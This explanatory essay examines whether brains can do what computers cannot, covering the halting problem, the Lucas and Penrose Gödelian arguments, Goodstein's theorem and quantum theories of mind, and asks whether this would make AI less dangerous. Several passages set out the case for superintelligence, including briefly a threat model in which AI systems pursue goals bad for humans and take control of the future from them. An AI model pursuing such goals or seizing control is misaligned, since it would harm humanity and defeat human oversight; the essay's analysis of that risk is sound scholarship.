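# Are brains more powerful than computers, and would that make AI less dangerous?

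## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some philosophers and scientists hold that the human brain can do something no digital computer can do, however fast the machine or clever the program. The claim goes back at least to 1961, when the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of logic that people are more sophisticated than any machine. It has since become relevant to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers warn that it could, but if no computer can equal the brain, their worry may be unfounded. The argument has the following steps.

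1. Human brains can do something that digital computers cannot do, or cannot feasibly do.
2. So AI cannot match the human mind.
3. An existential catastrophe from AI requires AI that matches or exceeds the human mind.
4. So an existential catastrophe from AI is impossible, or much less likely than the warnings suggest.

Step 1 is the superiority premise, and the move from it to the conclusion is the inference to safety. The two are independent, because someone can believe that brains exceed computers and still fear what computers may do, or see nothing special in brains and expect no catastrophe for other reasons. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if AI will always run on digital computers and a machine would need the special thing brains do in order to match a human mind. Step 3 is a claim about catastrophes and needs its own defence.

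### Turing machines and the halting problem

The strictest versions of the superiority premise concern what a computer can compute at all, given unlimited time and memory. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the standard model in 1936. A Turing machine has a paper tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules determines whether the machine prints a symbol, erases one or moves the tape one square, and which state it is in next. The machine carries out long multiplication, and all its more elaborate calculations, as long chains of these steps.

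Turing based his machine on the human "computers" of 1936, clerks who calculated by rote. Its tape and internal states stand in for the clerk's paper and states of mind. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine. Its tape holds a description of the other machine as a finite list of instructions, now called a program, and the universal machine carries them out one by one. This is a basic logical model of nearly every modern digital computer, except that real computers have finite memory. No laptop or data centre can therefore compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, and the same limit applies to software such as ChatGPT.

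Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines such a procedure as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Church defined the calculable functions very differently from Turing, but both definitions pick out the same functions, which logicians count as strong evidence for the thesis. People disagree about whether it can be proved. Turing thought it could not, and described the status of a closely related thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition".

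There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best-known example is the halting problem, which writers commonly credit to Turing, although the logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s. The problem is to compute the function *h*, whose value is 1 if a given machine, started on a given tape, eventually stops, and 0 if it runs for ever. Running the machine is not enough to compute *h*, because a machine that is still going after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never.

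A short argument shows that no program can compute *h* correctly in every case. Suppose that some Turing machine H did. An engineer could then use H as a component in another machine, D. Given the description of any machine M, D uses H to compute whether M would stop if started on its own description. If H outputs 1, meaning that M would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs 0, D stops. Now suppose D is started on its own description. If D stops, H must have output 1, so D loops for ever. If D loops for ever, H must have output 0, so D stops. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

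Logicians call a function like *h* non-computable, and non-computability is common. We can list all programs in order, so there are no more programs than whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are far more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have decimal expansions that no program can print.

An imaginary device could still compute *h*. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It begins by writing 0 on a square reserved for the answer, then simulates the machine in question and changes the 0 to a 1 if that machine stops. After two moments the square holds the right value. Nobody has built such a device, and physics may make it impossible, but its description contains no contradiction.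 It is therefore conceivable that a brain could compute something no Turing machine can, and whether human brains do so is a question of fact.

### What the thesis leaves open

The Church–Turing thesis alone does not settle that question, because it concerns what a person can achieve by rote, and what neurons do may or may not be a procedure of that kind. The philosopher John Searle was therefore mistaken when he wrote in 1992 that, given the thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Another philosopher, Jack Copeland, calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. It is easy to make. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on The Brains Blog, describes the writer's astonishment at finding the fallacy in the printed version of their own encyclopedia entry on AI. Extending the thesis from people working by rote to brains requires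 a stronger claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, on which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that as an open question.

The existence of non-computable functions does not by itself support the superiority premise, because a clerk who follows rules cannot compute *h* any more than a machine can. Anyone who bases the premise on non-computability must show either that people achieve something non-computable when they are not working by rote, for instance through mathematical insight, or that brain tissue does something non-computable, whether or not the person is aware of it.

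### Meanings of "more powerful"

Non-computability is only one thing people mean when they call the brain more powerful than a computer. In the arguments from Gödel's theorem, quantum physics and analog signals, the phrase means that the brain computes more functions than a computer, or reaches results that no program can. The argument that nobody can model human intelligence mathematically is similar. A computer can run only what someone has expressed in mathematical form, so it could not run a mind that nobody could describe mathematically.

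A claim about learning is more modest and therefore harder to dismiss. On this view, everything the brain does may be computable, but the right program is hard to find. A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but would need resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. For example, the truth-table method checks whether a logical formula is true in all circumstances by listing every combination of true and false for its variables, one per row. Each new variable doubles the number of rows, so ten variables need 1,024 rows, thirty need more than a billion, and a hundred need about 10³⁰. The method is a fixed procedure in the technical sense, but it is useless for large formulas. The argument that machines cannot learn human-like cognition from data rests on this kind of intractability.

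Other writers mean that brains have understanding or consciousness. On this view, a machine might give every answer a person would and still understand nothing. The claim that minds need living tissue is about power in this sense. "More powerful" can also mean only that the brain does the same work with less energy. This is what the claim that brains are more efficient hardware means, and it could be true even if a computer can do everything a brain does by using more energy.

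These meanings are easy to confuse, and a good argument for one may not support another. For example, the brain's low energy use is not evidence that thought is non-computable, and a theorem about Turing machines does not settle any question about consciousness.

### The case for superintelligence

The superiority premise would block an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made famous. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make,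 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already allowed that such an explosion might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this reasoning into an argument with three premises.

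1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is AI of that level, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI beyond the most intelligent human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Writing in 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

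Good's reasoning supports the third premise. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation yielded only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 21% above the starting point, and there would be no explosion. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. But he suspects that returns would, if anything, grow, because modest differences in ability between people already make large differences to what they can design.

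Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that engineers usually improve on their own methods. Someone who has written a program or learning algorithm that reaches human level can probably write a better one. The exception is emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Making the simulation more exact would not make it more intelligent. Emulations running on faster hardware, for instance, might still help researchers find a method with more room for improvement.

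To conclude that superintelligence would be catastrophic, the argument also needs the claim that such systems could have goals harmful to people. Katja Grace set out the usual version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) to look for gaps in it. In that version, superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad by human standards because nobody knows how to instil good ones reliably, and the systems would be able to take control of the future from humans.

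The superiority premise bears most directly on Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will exist. He gives two arguments for it. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be AI. Lucas denies that the brain is a mere machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Searle accepts that the brain could be emulated but denies that the emulation would have a mind.

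There are two standard replies to such objections. Computational equivalence is the claim that brains and general-purpose computers can compute the same functions, given enough time and memory. Substrate independence is the claim that a mental capacity depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. If both are true, the superiority premise fails where it rests on computability or living tissue. Neither claim answers objections about energy or learning, where the dispute is over whether computers have enough time and memory.

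Chalmers has a further reply that would work even if computational equivalence were false, because the argument does not require AI to be a digital computer. Penrose holds that the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, but these are still physical, and if brains can exploit them, perhaps artificial systems can too. Chalmers answers Searle that intelligence can be measured by behaviour alone for this purpose, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. If brains owe their abilities to physics that nobody yet understands, engineers will have to understand it first, so the reply to Penrose leaves the danger in place but further off. That reply fails if something non-physical steers human behaviour and nobody can emulate or recreate it. In that case, Chalmers concedes, human-level AI may be impossible. He sees little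 evidence for such a non-physical influence but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

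## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that brains are more powerful than computers starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could follow can prove every truth of arithmetic. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued that human mathematicians escape this limit, so the mind must do something that no computer can do. Most logicians reject the argument, but they disagree about which step is wrong, and the flaw in Penrose's best version is hard to find.

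### How to build a Gödel sentence

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, exact enough for a computer to check any proof. The statements that follow from the axioms are the system's theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if all its theorems are true. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has axioms for addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that, for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement that F cannot prove.

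Gödel's proof constructs such a statement, called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). He began by coding formulas as numbers. If the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, the formula "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 2, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three prime numbers gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who knows the code can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. "Number y codes a proof in F of formula number x" is therefore a statement about two whole numbers, and a computer can check it.

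The next step makes a formula refer to itself. Let U(x) be the formula "F has no proof of the formula you get by putting the number x into formula number x". This is a formula of arithmetic, so it has its own number, u. Putting u into it gives U(u), which means that F has no proof of the formula you get by putting u into formula number u. That formula is U(u) itself. So U(u), the Gödel sentence, is true if and only if F cannot prove it. This resembles the proof about the halting problem, where the machine D received its own description as input.

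Suppose F proves G(F). Some number would then code the proof, and a calculation in F would confirm this, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof. That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G(F). That is what G(F) means, so G(F) is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which we have just seen it cannot. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The logician Solomon Feferman notes in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic proves the statement "G(F) is true if and only if F is consistent". Anyone who claims to see that G(F) is true is therefore claiming to see that F is consistent, and most of the dispute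 is about whether people can see that.

### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) tried to refute mechanism, the view that a machine could be a complete model of the mind. Lucas (2003) later recalled, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, that he was responding to Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His argument has five steps.

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of built-in assumptions and of kinds of operation.
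2. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine produces as true is then a theorem of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true.
5. So a person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

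An engineer could respond by adding G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine corresponds to a new formal system, which has a new Gödel sentence. If the engineer programs the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences for ever, some finite rule must generate them, and the system that includes this rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must first name a definite machine, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. Adding a randomising device would not help the mechanist. If the device chose only among valid steps, the theorem would still apply, and if it also chose among invalid ones, the machine would not resemble an intelligent mind.

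Lucas claims less than people often suppose. He accepts that machines will be able to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour and will outdo people at many tasks, and he calls the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. One failure is enough for his argument because he wants to show that minds and machines are different, not which is superior. He allows that a very complicated system of "valves and relays" might one day answer the Gödel question correctly. In that case, he writes, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine. Most people would still call it AI, so even if Lucas is right about everything, he has not shown that an artificial mind is impossible.

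### Whether people can know their own consistency

The weak point is step 4. Gödel's proof shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To outdo the machine by knowing that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that this requires a good understanding of F. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains his objection: people understand some systems well enough to write down their Gödel sentences, but a system that captured the human mind would probably be far too complex. On this view, the argument shows only that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or people cannot comprehend the one that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence. That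 may be so, but he would also need grounds for thinking that the system was consistent, which are harder to find.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a possible example of such a system in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995). A program that simulated an idealised mathematician might fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book. It could generate exactly the rules that the mathematician knowingly relies on, all of which people recognise as sound, without anyone being able to tell from the code that it did so. Putnam accuses Lucas of treating the ordinary claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent as if it were the vast arithmetical sentence that would result from turning those methods into a formal system. A mathematician could be confident of the ordinary claim and have no idea whether the arithmetical sentence was true.

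Before Lucas published, Putnam had also suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, and step 3 fails. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw the contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, having to assume something does not make it true, and in some logics a contradiction does not imply everything, so an inconsistent reasoner need not assert everything.

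In 1962, C. H. Whiteley responded to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he does not, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. Few people would conclude from this that the rest of us have a mental power Lucas lacked. Whiteley's sentence suggests that people, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth about themselves.

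### Turing and fallible machines

Turing had considered the objection before Lucas made it. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it is not expected to be infallible. In his 1950 paper he added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine. Lucas quotes him as writing, "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replied that he did not need to beat all machines, only whichever one a mechanist proposed as a model of the mind. That is a fair answer to Turing's point about beating all machines, but it does not address his point about fallibility.

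Lucas thought that a machine which made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. Putnam disagreed. He argued that we would need a program that can revise its conclusions to simulate mathematicians who sometimes change their minds, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

A simple program for the halting problem illustrates the difference. Asked whether a given Turing machine will ever stop, the program first answers "no", then runs the machine and changes its answer to "yes" if the machine stops. Its last answer is always correct, but a person watching can't be sure that a "no" will never change. No program can give the right answer in every case and also confirm that it is final. Gödel's theorem is about systems in which a theorem, once proved, stays proved. Programs that revise their answers have other limits, but not this one, and human mathematicians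 look more like these programs than like a machine that never retracts an answer.

Turing did not think the theorem made machines harmless. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

### Penrose's new argument

Penrose learned of Gödel's theorem in a course on logic at Cambridge in the early 1950s. Penrose (1996) recalls that he had until then held something close to the view that thinking is computation, and that the theorem alone changed his mind. He defended his new view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and inferred from it that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate.

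In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose makes two Gödelian arguments. One begins with the claim that human mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. Critics mostly accept this, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose argues that this is implausible because the algorithm would consist of axioms and rules, and mathematicians would hardly depend on rules that seemed dubious to them. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a neat logical system. Any such program can be converted mathematically into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

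Penrose also doubted that evolution could have produced such an algorithm, because skill at advanced mathematics gave our remote ancestors no advantage. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. That is plausible, but it supports his conclusion only if the general capacity is non-computable, which is the point in dispute.

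The other argument, which Penrose calls the central new one, does not require anyone to inspect an algorithm and judge it sound. Chalmers thinks most commentators missed it because it comes late in a long chapter. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning. For short, "I am F".
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So if I am F, then F is sound.
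3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added to it. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound. So if I am F, then F′ is sound too.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and I can see that it is.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. But under the supposition I am reasoning with F and the statement "I am F", which is all that F′ contains. So F′ can prove whatever I can now see, including its own Gödel sentence.
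7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

A dialogue in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) shows why Penrose needs F′. An experimenter tells a mathematician that a certain Turing machine T computes everything he says. The mathematician replies that he is sound, so T must be sound, so T's Gödel sentence is true. The experimenter asks whether he will assert that sentence outright. He cannot, because he has reason to believe it only if T computes him. He has drawn a conclusion from something the experimenter told him, not outdone T by his own powers. Penrose answers this objection by building the extra information into the system, so that F′ and the mathematician start from the same assumptions.

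### Testing the steps

Feferman found a number of technical errors in the book's treatment of Gödel's theorem. One of them shows why steps 2 and 3 must be stated in terms of soundness and not just consistency. Penrose wrote that if a system F is consistent, adding G(F) to it gives another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the new axiom. The system's Gödel sentence amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. That claim implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the axiom, so adding the sentence makes the system inconsistent. This can happen because a consistent system, unlike a sound one, can have false theorems.

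Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors alone do not undermine Penrose's case. Feferman himself finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians arrive at proofs through insight and trial reasoning rather than by working through every possible derivation. Yet he says that Penrose's argument does not strengthen that conviction.

Chalmers disputes step 2. He argues that the claim "I know that I am sound" leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers. His argument applies to any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and has the following properties.

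- If it asserts something, it can also assert that it believes it, and it knows this about itself.
- It knows that it believes the logical consequences of its beliefs.
- It asserts, with complete certainty, that its beliefs are consistent.

Gödel's method for making a formula refer to itself also yields a sentence S that means "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believes S, then it believes that it does not believe S. Since it is aware of its own beliefs, it also believes that it does believe S. Believing S would therefore make it inconsistent, and the reasoner can work this out. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is S, so the reasoner now believes S and is inconsistent.

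Penrose derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that he was a formal system and that he knew he was sound, and he rejected the first. Chalmers shows that the second leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a program, so there is no need to reject the first. He concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it with unassailable certainty.

Penrose replied that a reasoner gets into this difficulty only if it can make assertions about any subject. He restricts his argument to assertions that a particular Turing machine never stops. An ideal being that asserted all the true sentences of this kind and no false ones could privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because it would not be a Turing machine and "I do not believe S" is not a sentence it may assert.

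The example shows that a non-computable mind could trust itself completely and still be consistent, but not that human minds are of that kind. A mechanist can say that people trust their mathematics with good reason, but without the absolute certainty that step 2 requires. The statement "I am F", which the argument adds to F, also raises a difficulty because it is not a claim that some Turing machine never stops. According to Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to sentences about truth and provability. Such notions easily produce paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, concludes that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. He finds a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but judges the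 resulting argument implausible.

The "I" in the argument is also an idealisation. Real mathematicians make mistakes that can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable and that he is concerned with what people can establish in principle. Putnam objects that discovering the program in an actual mathematician's brain would be quite different from discovering one for an ideal mathematician. Penrose concedes that it may "seem not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he then asks how they manage to approach that ideal. This concession matters for the debate about AI because an AI system that matched every mathematician who has ever lived would be compatible with Penrose's conclusion about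 the ideal one.

Savelyev's later defence of the argument avoids Gödel's theorem and requires soundness only in a limited respect. But he concludes only that at least one human being, as part of a certain simple physical system, cannot be both computable and sound in his sense. Someone who thinks people are unsound even in that limited respect can accept Savelyev's theorem and still believe that the brain is a computer.

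### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind could devise would settle them. His examples were problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose that a machine could produce exactly those arithmetical statements that an idealised human mind could ever prove, and that all of them are true. The machine then corresponds to a sound formal system F, which cannot prove the true statement G(F). Since the mind can prove only what the machine can, it cannot prove G(F) either. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are some truths it can never prove.

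This conclusion has held up much better than the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and Koellner shows that it is provable in a formal theory of truth and provability. However, Feferman cites a warning from the logician George Boolos that it is far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine, or how a machine would represent one. If the question does make sense, the theorem leaves both options open, and both could be true. Lucas and Penrose need a reason to reject the possibility of absolutely unsolvable problems. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected it too, and he may have been right, but that conviction about the reach of human reason does not follow from the theorem.

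### Goodstein sequences and a chess position

In 2018 Penrose presented his view to a general audience at a United Nations summit (caption transcript of ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote*, 2018). He described a theorem that people can understand but that ordinary mathematical induction cannot prove. He did not name it, but his description fits the theorem that the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

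A Goodstein sequence begins with any whole number, written in base 2 as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents also written in base 2. The next number comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1. The one after that comes from writing the result in base 3 in the same way, changing every 3 to a 4, and subtracting 1 again. The base goes up by one at each step. The calculation starting from 3 is as follows.

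| Base | The number in that base | After raising the base | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 = 2¹ + 1 | 3¹ + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 = 3¹ | 4¹ = 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Once the base is larger than the number, raising the base no longer changes the number, and the subtractions bring it down to 0.

If we start from 4 instead, we write it in base 2 as 2², which becomes 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. The next terms are 41, 60, 83 and 109, and the numbers keep rising for an enormous number of steps. Yet this sequence also reaches 0, after about 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that such a sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

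The proof replaces the base in each term with ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number. The sequence from 4 then becomes ω^ω, 2ω² + 2ω + 2, 2ω² + 2ω + 1, 2ω² + 2ω, 2ω² + ω + 5, and so on. Raising the base does not change these expressions, because ω has replaced it, but subtracting 1 always makes them smaller. Infinite numbers of this kind cannot decrease for ever, so the sequence must reach 0.

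Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Penrose takes this to show that human understanding goes beyond rules. It does go beyond the rules of Peano arithmetic, but a computer can use other rules too. The argument just given proves the theorem from the standard axioms of set theory, which is a formal system whose proofs a computer can check. Penrose also said that no conceivable computer could run through all the steps from 4, but no person could either. People use the proof instead of running through the steps, and a program can do the same.

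Penrose's other example was a chess position he had made up. He said a little understanding is enough to see how to play it, but the program Fritz, which plays at grandmaster level, made a stupid mistake and lost. A person can then work out which insight the program was missing and add it, he said, so that the program does not make that mistake again. People can keep doing this, which he called an optimistic thought. He still held that the program would understand nothing and that the insights would come from human beings. But if people can turn each insight into an algorithm once they see it clearly, Penrose has not identified any particular task that computers will never be able to do.

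### AI mathematics in 2026

Since then, AI systems have begun to solve research-level problems without a person supplying the key insight each time. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections cannot explain most of such a large rise.

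On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof leaves little room for error in the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. OpenAI says the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain mistakes (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Mathematicians need to check these manuscripts and have had almost no time to do so.

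Results like these count against the idea that Gödel's theorem would keep computers out of serious mathematics. They do not refute Lucas, who predicted that machines would outdo people in many ways and claimed only that each machine would fail on its own Gödel sentence. The Lean proofs fit his account, since each is a derivation in a formal system that, if consistent, cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

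No list of solved problems, however long, could settle whether human thought is computable. The philosopher David Boyer noted in 1983 that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, and that a machine could in principle contain all of it. Lucas replied that the question was what a living person could still go on to do. By the same reasoning, no future success of AI could refute the claim of non-computability, because computability concerns infinitely many possible questions and a test can include only some of them. AI's failures are not evidence for the claim either. Fritz lost Penrose's chess game because it lacked an idea that a programmer could add, and a computer that fails to solve a problem today may only need a better program.

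## The claim that brains use non-computable quantum physics

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is not computable. He also holds that the brain obeys the same physical laws as everything else. If he is right about both, some physical process must be non-computable, and the brain must use it. In the mid-1990s he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process is a gravitational effect on protein structures inside neurons, a theory they call orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Physicists have tested parts of the theory and ruled out one version of the gravitational effect, but no experiment has tested whether the process is non-computable.

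### The gap in quantum mechanics

In the 2018 keynote that ITU transcribed, Penrose described finding his candidate by going through the theories of physics and ruling out those that a computer could simulate. A computer can simulate general relativity well enough for physicists to calculate the signal that two merging black holes should produce and pick it out of the noise in a detector. Most of quantum mechanics is computable too, because a computer can solve its central equation, the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a physical system changes over time.

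Schrödinger's equation allows superpositions, in which a particle is in some sense in two places at once, but it never turns a superposition into a single outcome. Schrödinger illustrated this with a cat that the equation would leave both dead and alive. Nobody observes this, so textbooks add a rule that a measurement makes the superposition collapse at random into one of its alternatives, with probabilities that the theory supplies. The rule does not specify which physical interactions count as measurements. Penrose thinks the theory is missing a real physical process here, and collapse is the one step he could not see how to simulate on a computer.

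That is a reason to investigate collapse, but not evidence that it is non-computable. Nobody has a complete theory of collapse, so nobody can check whether a computer could simulate it. Penrose himself regards the theory as still undiscovered, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*. Some physicists also deny that collapse happens. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the alternatives continue to exist. Penrose said in 2018 that Stephen Hawking might have taken this view. If the interpretation is correct, collapse never happens, so it can't be a source of non-computable physics.

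### Collapse in microtubules

Penrose's proposal is that gravity causes collapse. In general relativity mass curves spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places curves spacetime in two ways at once. Penrose argues that this state is unstable and lasts for about

τ ≈ ħ / E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, roughly 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a solid object, E is the energy needed to pull two overlapping copies of it apart against their mutual gravity until they occupy the two places in the superposition. More mass means a larger E and a faster collapse, so a single electron could stay in a superposition for longer than any experiment lasts, while a cat's superposition would collapse almost at once. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti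 and colleagues, 2026) explains that the physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same formula by a different route.

Penrose could not see how neurons would exploit this until he learned about microtubules from Hameroff. Microtubules are hollow tubes that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Each is 24 billionths of a metre across, with walls made of 13 columns of the protein tubulin. In *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, Hameroff considers them suitable because they form a regular lattice, their subunits' states depend on quantum effects, and the cell isolates them from their surroundings some of the time. He also believes that anaesthetics remove consciousness by acting on microtubules.

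The theory describes a repeating cycle.

1. Each tubulin molecule can take more than one shape, and many of them enter a superposition of shapes.
2. A gel of another protein, actin, forms around the microtubules and shields them. The superposition develops according to Schrödinger's equation, much as a calculation does in a quantum computer.
3. After a time of about ħ/E the superposition collapses, and each tubulin settles into one shape. The theory identifies such events with moments of conscious experience.
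4. The gel turns back to liquid, and the outcome affects the activity of the neuron's synapses and membrane.

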